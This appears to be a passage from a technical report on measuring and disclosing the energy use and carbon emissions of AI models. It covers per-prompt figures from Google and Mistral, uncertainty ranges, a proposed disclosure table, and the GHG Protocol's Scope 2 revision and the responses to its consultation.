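Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of CO2e for the median Gemini text prompt. They also cite a life-cycle assessment that the French company Mistral published in July 2025 with the environmental agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. The assessment gives 1.14 grams for a 400-token response from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat. By these figures, the Mistral response emits about 38 times as much.

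Google's figure is market-based. Of the unrounded 0.033 grams, 0.023 came from electricity at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's 2024 factor after clean-power purchases. The other 0.010 grams is mostly from making the hardware. Google's location-based factor for 2024 was 345 grams, so the electricity comes to 0.24 watt-hours × 0.345, or 0.083 grams. With the hardware, the location-based total is 0.093 grams. (Scaling the whole 0.033 by 345 ÷ 94 would give 0.121, which is 30% too high.)

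The gap is now a factor of 12. Restating Mistral's figure as well would require its energy, PUE and emission factor, and none of these appear in the accounts of the assessment by Elsworth and colleagues and Llopis-Garcia. The carbon figure is compatible with very different amounts of electricity. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at the French factor of 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, the response used 20 watt-hours, or 83 times the Gemini prompt's energy. At the world average of 483 grams, it used 2.4 watt-hours, or 10 times the Gemini prompt's energy.

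Both companies also publish water use, at 45 millilitres for Mistral and 0.26 for Google. Google counts only water that evaporates while cooling its data centres, at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. At that rate, 45 millilitres would correspond to 39 watt-hours, nearly twice the most energy consistent with Mistral's carbon figure, even on French electricity. Mistral's figure therefore probably includes water that Google leaves out, such as that used by power stations and chip factories, although a site that uses far more cooling water could also explain the difference.

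The functional units don't match either. Mistral states the length of the response but not of the prompt, and Google gives no token counts. To get its "median", Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. The 0.24 watt-hours is therefore an average for one model, probably a small one, whereas Mistral's figure is for Mistral Large 2, its biggest general model at the time. Both figures exclude training.

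The date of a figure can matter more than any of this. Google says the energy of its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. That implies about 7.9 watt-hours a year earlier, or 2.9 grams at Google's location-based factor for 2023, which is more than double the Mistral figure. Comparing one company's 2024 figure with another's 2025 figure may therefore mostly reflect a year of progress.

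The comparison supports only the conclusion that a typical Gemini prompt in May 2025 caused roughly a tenth of the carbon emissions of a 400-token response from Mistral Large 2, on a location basis. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much of that difference comes from efficiency.

### Other providers' figures per prompt

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* lists two other figures from companies beside Google's.

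| Company | Energy | Statistic | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | average query | not stated |
| Google, August 2025 | 0.24 Wh | median, by model | metered servers, idle machines and overhead |
| Microsoft Research, 2026 | 0.31 Wh | median prompt | modelled servers and overhead, no idle capacity |

The three figures lie within 42% of one another, but that does not by itself make them comparable. OpenAI's comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that gives no method. Microsoft's comes from a model of large systems on H100 servers rather than a measurement of a product. Llopis-Garcia found no major provider that publishes its energy per token, which a customer would need to convert all three to the same unit.

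A change of boundary can easily produce a gap larger than 42%. Elsworth and colleagues recalculated their own figure the way a typical benchmark would, counting only the AI chips and only the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Their estimate for the median prompt fell from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours. They also cite two benchmarks of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that found about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt, a sixfold difference.

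OpenAI's average and the two medians are also different statistics. A few long requests use most of the energy, so an average is normally well above a median. In the model in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. A university that multiplied a typical figure by its number of visible prompts would underestimate its total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because of those long requests and partly because AI agents make further calls to the model that users don't see. A service with a lower median than another can therefore use more electricity in total.

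### Putting a range on an estimate

An estimate with a range is easier to compare than a single number, provided the reader knows what the range covers. If each input could be too high or too low by some factor k, and the errors are independent, the factors combine as follows:

k = exp √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²]

The logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the squares and square root allow for the chance that independent errors partly cancel. The result is exact if each input follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed bell curve that cannot go below zero.

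Suppose we know the IT energy in the 1,000 MWh example to within a factor of 1.5, the PUE to within 1.15 and the emission factor to within 1.3. The formula gives a combined factor of 1.65. Multiplying the three would give 2.2, but only if every error were at its limit in the same direction. With a PUE of 1.21 and an emission factor of 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, the estimate is 448 tonnes, with a range of about 270 to 740.

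Most of the uncertainty comes from the IT energy figure. Learning the exact PUE would narrow the uncertainty factor only from 1.65 to 1.62, while learning the exact IT energy would narrow it to 1.35. An estimator with limited time should work on the energy figure first.

When the inputs have distributions that are hard to combine with a formula, or some inputs depend on others, researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input from its assumed distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Researchers usually report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

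*Measured from the feed* used 10,000 draws of its inputs to estimate the electricity use and emissions of the world's AI video generators in 2026. The median for electricity was 724 GWh, and the top of the range (1,161 GWh) was 2.4 times the bottom (477 GWh). The median for emissions was 124,000 tonnes, and the range ran from 24,000 to 409,000 tonnes, a factor of 17. The paper then varied one input at a time. PUE changed the electricity total more than any other input, but the grid's emission factor changed emissions five times as much as PUE did.

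The two ranges imply that the emission factor alone varies about fifteenfold. The factor comes from European grids and isn't weighted by where the videos were made, because nobody outside the companies knows. Most of the seventeenfold range therefore reflects uncertainty about location, which a provider could remove by naming the country.

### Ranges are assumptions too

The width of a range depends on the distributions researchers choose for its inputs. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* draws PUE from a log-normal distribution with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1.05 and 1.40, a range taken from the Microsoft study. According to the paper, this distribution describes plausible hosting arrangements, not a measured population of data centres.

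Suppose another analyst assumes a PUE distribution with a mean of 1.49, close to the average site in Uptime's survey. Both choices are defensible, since the 1.05 to 1.40 range suits very large modern sites and the 1.49 mean suits data centres in general. At 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, the range puts the 1,000 MWh example between 389 and 518 tonnes, while a PUE of 1.49 gives 551. The second analyst's central estimate is outside the first one's range only because they assumed different kinds of data centre.

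*Measured from the feed* must also have used a wider PUE distribution than 1.05 to 1.40. Varying PUE alone moved its electricity total by 417 GWh, or 58% of the median. Since PUE can't be below 1.0, the distribution's 95th percentile must be nearly 1.6 or higher.

A range also excludes uncertainty from anything its author did not vary. For a mid-sized model, Llopis-Garcia gives a range of −18% to +29% from uncertainty in the inputs. Assuming a less efficient way of running the same model raises the result by a factor of 2.8, far outside that range, and Llopis-Garcia reports it separately. A reader who saw only the range would think the figure much more certain than it is.

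### When a ranking survives the uncertainty

Comparing two estimates requires knowing the uncertainty of their ratio, which can be much larger or much smaller than the uncertainty of either total. Suppose one model's emissions are estimated at 600 tonnes and another's at 444, a ratio of 1.35. If each total could be wrong by a factor of 1.65 for unrelated reasons, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 2.0, and the second model could easily have emitted more than the first.

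If both models trained in the same building in the same months, and the operator metered the servers to within 5%, any error in the PUE or the emission factor changes both totals by the same percentage and cancels in the ratio. Only the meter errors remain, so the ratio is between about 1.26 and 1.45, and the ranking is secure even if both totals are uncertain.

The *LLaMA* paper's finding that BLOOM's training emissions were higher than OPT's depends on this kind of cancellation. Both estimates multiply chip-hours by 400 watts, a PUE of 1.1 and 385 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. If the A100 chips averaged 300 watts in both runs, both totals would fall by a quarter and BLOOM's would still be 34% higher. Only something that differs between the runs can change the ranking. One candidate is OPT's chip-hours, because *LLaMA* assumed that 992 chips ran for 34 days. If they ran for about 45 days,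 the two estimates would be about equal.

The conclusion that GPT-3 used more energy than BLOOM is more secure, because it holds for every boundary tried above, with ratios from 1.9 to 3.0.

Errors shared across requests make an estimated total less certain because they don't average out. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* tested its model's predictions of chip speed on 13 public benchmarks and found errors that would put the energy off by a factor of about 2.1 in either direction at the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the simulation drew a new error for every request, the errors would average out, and the total for 10,000 similar requests would look accurate to within about 1%. But a model that is wrong about one request is probably wrong in the same direction about the rest, so the simulation draws one error for each imagined institution and applies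 it to all of that institution's requests, which keeps the range of totals wide.

Shared errors also mean that two estimates can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. The paper estimates that a 20,000-student university's AI use takes 17 MWh a year in 2026, with a range of 3 to 47, and 287 MWh in a 2030 scenario of heavy use, with a range of 42 to 831. The ranges overlap slightly, but if the model overstates energy in one scenario, it probably overstates it in the other. The chance that heavy use in 2030 takes less electricity than present use is therefore much smaller than the overlap suggests.

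When comparing two workloads, an analyst can justifiably cancel PUE only if both ran in the same building, and the grid emission factor only if both ran on the same grid. If an analyst assumes a PUE of 1.2 for two models trained in different buildings, the 1.2 cancels, but the true values might be 1.09 and 1.52. The ratio of the two estimates could then be wrong by 39%, and the error would not be visible in the calculation.

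## Reporting an estimate so that others can compare it

The comparison of a Gemini prompt with a Mistral response remained unresolved because the available figures for Mistral include neither energy nor an emission factor. Reporting a few more figures with each carbon total would resolve most comparisons of this kind.

### A minimum disclosure

The table fills in those entries for the 1,000 MWh example, here an invented training run at a data centre in northern Virginia.

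| Entry | Example | Assumption it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | one final training run, without earlier experiments | that two totals cover the same kind of work |
| IT energy and metering point | 1,000 MWh, at the servers' power supplies | rated chip power times hours, with a multiplier for the rest of the server |
| PUE, with type and period | 1.20; this site, annual, category 3, year to June 2026 | a default between 1.0 and 1.67 |
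| Location | the PJM grid | a world average, or the average for the developer's home country |
| Emission factor, with source, year and basis | 343 g/kWh; eGRID fuel mix for 2023; annual average, combustion only | a calculator's built-in factor |
| Both Scope 2 totals | 412 t location-based; 103 t market-based, with long-term contracts covering three-quarters of the power | a guess about the operator's contracts |
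| On-site generation, by fuel | none | that the grid supplied everything |
| Range | 355 to 478 t, location-based | the reader's own guess at the uncertainty |

The PUE is category 3 because this operator metered the servers themselves.

An operator with its own generators should report, for each fuel, the amount burned and the electricity generated. Both totals in the table are Scope 2, so a site that runs on its own gas turbines could otherwise publish a disclosure that looks complete but includes almost no emissions.

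The range assumes that the operator knows the IT energy to within 5%, the PUE to within 2% and the emission factor to within 15%. The formula in the previous section combines these into an uncertainty factor of 1.16. For an outsider who could estimate the same workload's IT energy only to within a factor of 1.5, the range was about 270 to 740 tonnes.

A company willing to publish only one entry should choose the IT energy and its metering point, because readers can find a plausible PUE and grid factor elsewhere. A carbon total alone is the least useful entry, although companies publish it most often.

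### Proposals from researchers and standards bodies

Kaveh Mozafari, a physician at McGill University, proposes a similar list for research papers. Mozafari (2026), in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, published in the journal JMIR AI, asks authors for five things:

- the hardware, with a source for its manufacturing emissions
- the energy, metered if possible and otherwise estimated from power, utilisation and running time
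- the PUE and water use, from the operator or as a stated assumption with its source
- the grid factor, with its region, its time window and whether it is hourly or annual
- the workload, such as the number of tokens or images, and whether it is training or inference

This covers hardware and water, which the table above leaves out. It does not include the meter's location, whether the emission factor is combustion-only or life-cycle, or both Scope 2 totals. Mozafari's own scenarios show why those entries matter.

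A laboratory in Montreal fine-tunes a model on a single A100 chip, using 5.0 kWh. At 10 grams per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are 0.05 kg, with no PUE applied. At the 26.5 grams used earlier for Quebec, which is almost certainly a life-cycle factor, they would be 0.13 kg. Both factors could be labelled "Quebec, annual average".

In another scenario, a university cluster logs 1,400 chip-hours in a month and uses 1,900 kWh. Its A100 chips are rated at 400 watts each, so they account for at most 560 kWh. The remaining 1,340 kWh or more may have gone to the rest of the server and to idle hours, but the scenario doesn't include a breakdown. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.4 is correct only if all 1,900 kWh is IT energy.

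Mozafari's calculator also grades each workload from A to E by its carbon emissions per unit of computation, relative to a reference set of published workloads. The cluster's grade rises from C to B when it runs jobs in cleaner hours, because the average emission factor falls from 250 to 170 grams per kilowatt-hour, cutting emissions by 32%. The jobs still use the same amount of electricity. The grade is a fair summary of a workload's emissions, but the improvement from C to B does not mean that the model is more efficient.

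*A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications*, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, focuses on the functional unit. It recommends that climate modellers publish a model card with energy and carbon figures for the whole project, including every experimental run. It cites an estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller developers. If the 1,000 MWh example were a final run at a developer with the same proportions, the full programme would have used between about 4,400 and 10,400 MWh. The checklist also cites a survey in which three of twelve leading weather and climate models came with no computing figure, and the other nine with a figure for the final run only.

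A third proposal is already an international standard. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed the Software Carbon Intensity specification, which ISO and IEC adopted in 2024. It defines a score:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the energy the software uses, I is the emission factor of the electricity, M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the functional unit. Llopis-Garcia's factor for a mid-sized model, 0.119 kg per million effective tokens, already has this form.

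The specification does not let certificates or offsets lower the score, so nobody can reach zero by buying them. It also requires authors to name a functional unit. The foundation's extension for AI separates the emissions of building a model from those of using it, so a customer's score need not include the provider's training run. The weakness of a single score is that two services with very different energy use can both score 0.119 if their grids differ, so a report should give E, I and M alongside the score.

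### What existing rules require

All three proposals are voluntary. Several European rules require organisations to report figures that an estimator could use, but each rule covers a different part of the calculation, and the figures go to different recipients.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. They must also give information to businesses that build on the model, but it doesn't have to include energy consumption. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. The Act doesn't require developers to report a PUE, location or emission factor, and it doesn't specify where energy should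 be metered, but it lets the European Commission set a common method of measurement.

The EU's data-centre scheme, which produced the average PUE of 1.36 quoted earlier, has the opposite gap. Sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT capacity report their total energy, IT energy, water and renewable electricity every year. The Commission publishes national and EU totals but keeps each site's figures confidential, so an estimator cannot see the site PUE they need, although the database holds it. The database also does not link sites to the models that run there.

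The European Sustainability Reporting Standards require companies to report both location-based and market-based Scope 2 totals, as GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* (2025) points out, whereas the international IFRS standards require only the location-based total. EFRAG, the body that drafts the European standards, proposed a much shorter version in December 2025 that kept both totals. Lawmakers have meanwhile greatly reduced the number of companies that must report. A cloud provider's annual totals cover all its services, so they do not give a figure for any one model.

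Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each offer customers a tool that estimates the emissions from their own usage, broken down by service and region. Amazon's and Google's tools give both location-based and market-based figures, while Microsoft's has focused on market-based ones. The companies built these tools to report emissions in tonnes rather than energy use in kilowatt-hours.

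| Rule or tool | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | a model's energy | authorities, on request |
| EU data-centre scheme | a site's energy and PUE | authorities; the public sees totals |
| European reporting standards | a company's two Scope 2 totals | the public |
| Cloud customer tools | a customer's emissions by service and region | that customer |

A customer can estimate energy use from a location-based emissions figure. If the tool shows 412 tonnes of location-based Scope 2 emissions for a Virginia region, and the provider's method uses 343 grams per kilowatt-hour, the facility used about 1,200 MWh for that customer. Dividing by a published regional PUE of 1.20 gives 1,000 MWh of IT energy. As with restating a total, the figure has to be location-based and exclude manufacturing emissions. An exported figure should include its date and the version of the method,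 because the companies revise these tools.

### The GHG Protocol revision

Most of these rules and tools take their definitions of Scope 2 from the GHG Protocol, so the Protocol's revision will affect them. The organisation began the revision in 2022 and appointed a working group of about 45 specialists. In July 2025, its Independent Standards Board approved the group's proposals for public consultation. Companies would still report both a location-based and a market-based total, but under stricter rules.

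For the location-based total, the proposal requires a company to choose the emission factors for the most precise area and, among those, the one for the most precise time period. For example, a company with a national hourly factor and a local annual factor must use the local one. The proposal also ranks "consumption-based" factors, which account for electricity that a region imports and exports, above "production-based" ones, which average only the plants inside it.

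A company would have to use the most precise factor that matches the detail of its own electricity data and is "accessible", meaning free, public and from a credible source. A company with only an annual meter reading could keep using an annual factor, or it could use a load profile, a standard curve that spreads annual consumption over the hours of the year.

This ranking would remove some of the largest errors described earlier. For example, a data centre in Montreal could no longer use the Canadian average if a free factor for Quebec was available.

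The market-based proposals go further. In GHG Protocol's example, present rules let a building in California cover its night-time electricity with certificates from plants that generated in Texas during the day. The proposals would rule this out. Hourly matching would require large companies to hold certificates from the same hour as their consumption, and deliverability would require the certificates to come from plants that could plausibly supply the site through a connected grid. A company could still use a plant outside its own region if power prices showed spare transmission capacity between the two regions, or if contracts showed physical delivery.

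Another rule covers "standard supply service", the clean power that customers already pay for through ordinary tariffs or government programmes. Each customer could claim only its proportional share. If such power made up 20% of a grid's supply, a company would need certificates for the other 80% to report zero emissions.

Under the last change, companies would use the residual mix for electricity that no certificate or standard supply covers. If nobody publishes a residual mix, they would use a factor for fossil-fuel plants alone and could no longer fall back on the ordinary grid average.

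The combined effect is easiest to see on the invented grid from the section on emission factors. That grid gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 435 grams per kilowatt-hour. Assume that it has no published residual mix and no standard supply service, that the data centre draws constant power, and that a solar farm generates all its output in eight hours of the day.

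| Purchase for 1,200 MWh | Location-based | Market-based, present rules | Market-based, proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 261 t | 261 t | 522 t |
| Wind certificates from an unconnected grid | 261 t | 0 t | 522 t |
| Solar certificates from the same grid | 261 t | 0 t | 348 t |
| Nuclear certificates from the same grid | 261 t | 0 t | 0 t |

In the first row, the fossil default doubles the market-based total of a company that buys no certificates, although its electricity has not changed. If no customer on this grid held certificates, their reports would add up to twice what the plants emitted. The default prevents double counting of clean power by overcounting emissions, and the GHG Protocol's supporters defend it partly because a high default gives grid authorities a reason to publish a residual mix.

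### What respondents said

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants submitted 62% of them, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). GHG Protocol's longer *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the ratings for each proposal on a scale from 1 to 5.

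| Proposal | Ratings | Support (4 or 5) | Little or no support (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Deliverability | 875 | 30% | 59% |
| Ranking of location-based factors | 715 | 40% | 44% |
| Fossil default | 522 | 46% | 39% |
| New definition of the residual mix | 537 | 59% | 23% |
| Definition of "accessible" | 602 | 80% | 7% |

The respondents chose to answer, and many of them would have to pay for the change. Of the 429 companies that rated hourly matching, 82% gave it little or no support. The share was still about 60% among the other respondents, so corporate self-interest doesn't explain the whole result. Academics and non-profit groups split almost evenly. Support was strongest among data and software providers (81% of 21 ratings), which would sell the tools that hourly matching requires.

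Nellissery and Todea (2026), writing for a Canadian clean-power buyers' group in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, argue that the 70% mainly reflects worries about feasibility, and that most respondents recognised the value of closer matching. The group estimates the added cost of power purchase agreements at 98% to 139%. Feasibility was a leading complaint, since 86% of opponents cited the burden and cost of reporting. But 71% of opponents also doubted that hourly matching would make company accounts meaningfully more accurate, which is an objection to the idea itself.

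Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports very low support for hourly matching within the same grid region. Respondents' ratings of the residual mix and the fossil default fit Mohin's description, but their ratings of the two proposals that would change companies' purchasing most do not.

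WattTime, which supplies data on marginal emissions, campaigned against the package. WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* cites "an overwhelming body of academic research" as evidence that the requirements would do little for the climate. That overstates the agreement among researchers, because in the power-system models described in the section on clean-power contracts, hourly matching cut emissions further than annual matching did. WattTime proposes instead to credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid.

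Supporters of the deliverability rule pointed to Norway, which according to some respondents exports certificates for several times more power than its cables could carry. Opponents worried about losing the option to build where the grid is dirtiest. Three-quarters of those who gave deliverability a low rating expected buyers to switch from long-term contracts to spot purchases of certificates. If they are right, the rule would reduce long-term contracts, the kind of purchase most likely to add clean power.

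Respondents from Canada and New Zealand objected that a fossil default would misrepresent grids that run largely on renewables. At the rate for gas plants, 1,200 MWh in Quebec would come to 522 tonnes instead of 32. The rule on standard supply service might prevent this, since a government-owned utility runs most of Quebec's dams. Clean plants that don't qualify as standard supply would still be left out of the calculation.

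### Why neighbours might still report different totals

Many respondents agreed that a fixed ranking of location-based factors would make reporting more consistent among companies on the same grid. Others doubted it, because the ranking depends on what data each company has. Only some companies have hourly meter readings, and some may buy more detailed factors than the free ones, as the proposal allows.

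Suppose three data centres run on the hypothetical grid that emits 300 grams per kilowatt-hour during the twelve sunny hours of each day and 500 during the other twelve. Each uses 1,200 MWh at constant power.

- The one with hourly readings uses the free hourly factors and reports 480 tonnes.
- The one with only an annual reading uses the annual average of 420 grams and reports 504 tonnes.
- The one that buys a factor for a small local zone, at 380 grams, reports 456 tonnes.

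The highest total is 11% above the lowest, and the difference comes from the data used rather than the electricity. Letting companies buy emission factors also introduces a bias, because a company has little reason to pay for one that raises its total.

A flat profile, which spreads the year's consumption evenly over every hour, could easily fix part of this problem. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, the background post on matching, lists it among the options open to any company. Data centres draw nearly constant power, so the flat profile suits them better than it suits most businesses. The second data centre could use it and report 480 tonnes too. The proposal permits this for the location-based total but does not require it.

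Respondents raised other problems that a flat profile does not solve. If some companies use a local factor and others use the factor for the whole grid, their combined reports may count some plants twice. Avoiding that would require a separate average for everyone outside the local zones, which some respondents thought nobody could produce in practice. Official hourly data can also arrive one or two years late, so companies might have to restate old totals.

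The effect of using hourly factors depends on the load. Respondents cited a 2022 study by Miller and others in which annual averages overstated emissions by up to about 33% or understated them by up to about 22%, compared with hourly accounting. Companies with steady consumption told the GHG Protocol that they expected a small difference.

### The board's response and the timetable

In July 2026 the board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how buying clean power cuts emissions. Hourly matching is therefore one possible approach instead of the settled rule. If each company can choose its approach, company totals may be harder to compare unless every report names the one used.

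The GHG Protocol's plan to separate a company's report into three statements may also help. These would cover physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of the company's actions, such as financing a wind farm on a distant grid. The GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to start now to report the three separately, without subtracting one from another. An AI provider that publishes both Scope 2 totals, as in the disclosure table, has already done much of this.

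Sources give different dates for the new standard. When the GHG Protocol opened the consultation, it expected to hold a second one in 2026 and publish in 2027. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) repeated that timetable on 29 July. On the same day, the GHG Protocol announced that it would merge its company standards with ISO's, hold a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the fourth quarter of 2028. The later dates are the ones to use, since they come from the organisation itself and reflect the merger. Mohin told Trellis that it was unclear whether a separate Scope 2 draft would appear before then.

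The rules will not be binding as soon as they are published, because the original proposal gave companies several years to adopt them. Of the 404 respondents who said what year they could apply the location-based changes, 46% named one after 2030. Annual matching will therefore probably remain common in company reports into the 2030s.

Hourly information may arrive sooner through the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the initiative will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. A company can disclose its hourly match without changing how it calculates its total, so the requirement avoids much of the dispute over the GHG Protocol's rules.

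### Objections to disclosing more

Cost was the most common complaint about the location-based proposals. Of the 458 respondents who rated the effort, 86% rated it high. Moving from monthly to hourly data raises the number of readings per site from 12 to 8,760 a year, and a retailer with a thousand leased shops may have to ask a thousand landlords for them. Data centre operators would find this much easier because they have few sites with large loads, and some respondents noted that these sites often have their own hourly meters.

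One suggestion was to apply the rule first to buyers of more than 50 GWh a year, which is equivalent to drawing about 5.7 MW all year. This would cover every large AI data centre and exempt most other businesses. Respondents also proposed that utilities print emission factors on their bills, or that the GHG Protocol publish a free database of them. Neither is necessary for the disclosure table above, which needs only annual figures.

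Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Some respondents feared that hourly electricity data would reveal production cycles or when a building is occupied. For an AI developer, even an annual figure can be revealing. The Brookhaven server used about 0.99 kW per H100 chip while training, so a rival who learns that a run took 1,000 MWh of IT energy can infer roughly a million chip-hours. Meta and DeepSeek have published chip-hours for their models, but other developers treat the size of a training run as a trade secret.

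Anyone can calculate a run's energy use from its total emissions, the PUE and the emission factor, so a developer that publishes all three cannot keep the energy secret. A developer that wants to hide the size of a run has to withhold the total as well as the energy, or show the figures to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusion. Ernst & Young already reviews Alphabet's company-wide Scope 2 totals, and an auditor could check a model's energy in a similar way. Readers would then know that the estimate is sound, but they could not restate it for another grid.

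Site security is the weakest objection to disclosing location. Guidi and colleagues found 403 large American data centres using a commercial directory and satellite images, so the locations are not well hidden. An operator may reasonably refuse to say which building runs which model, but it can name the grid region instead with almost no loss of accuracy, because the average emission factor is the same across the region. It can also round the site's PUE to the nearest 0.05, which changes the result by about 2%.

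These compromises work best for models in commercial service. A provider can publish every entry in the table for its service and keep its sales volumes private, because PUE and the energy and emissions per million tokens don't show how many tokens it sold.
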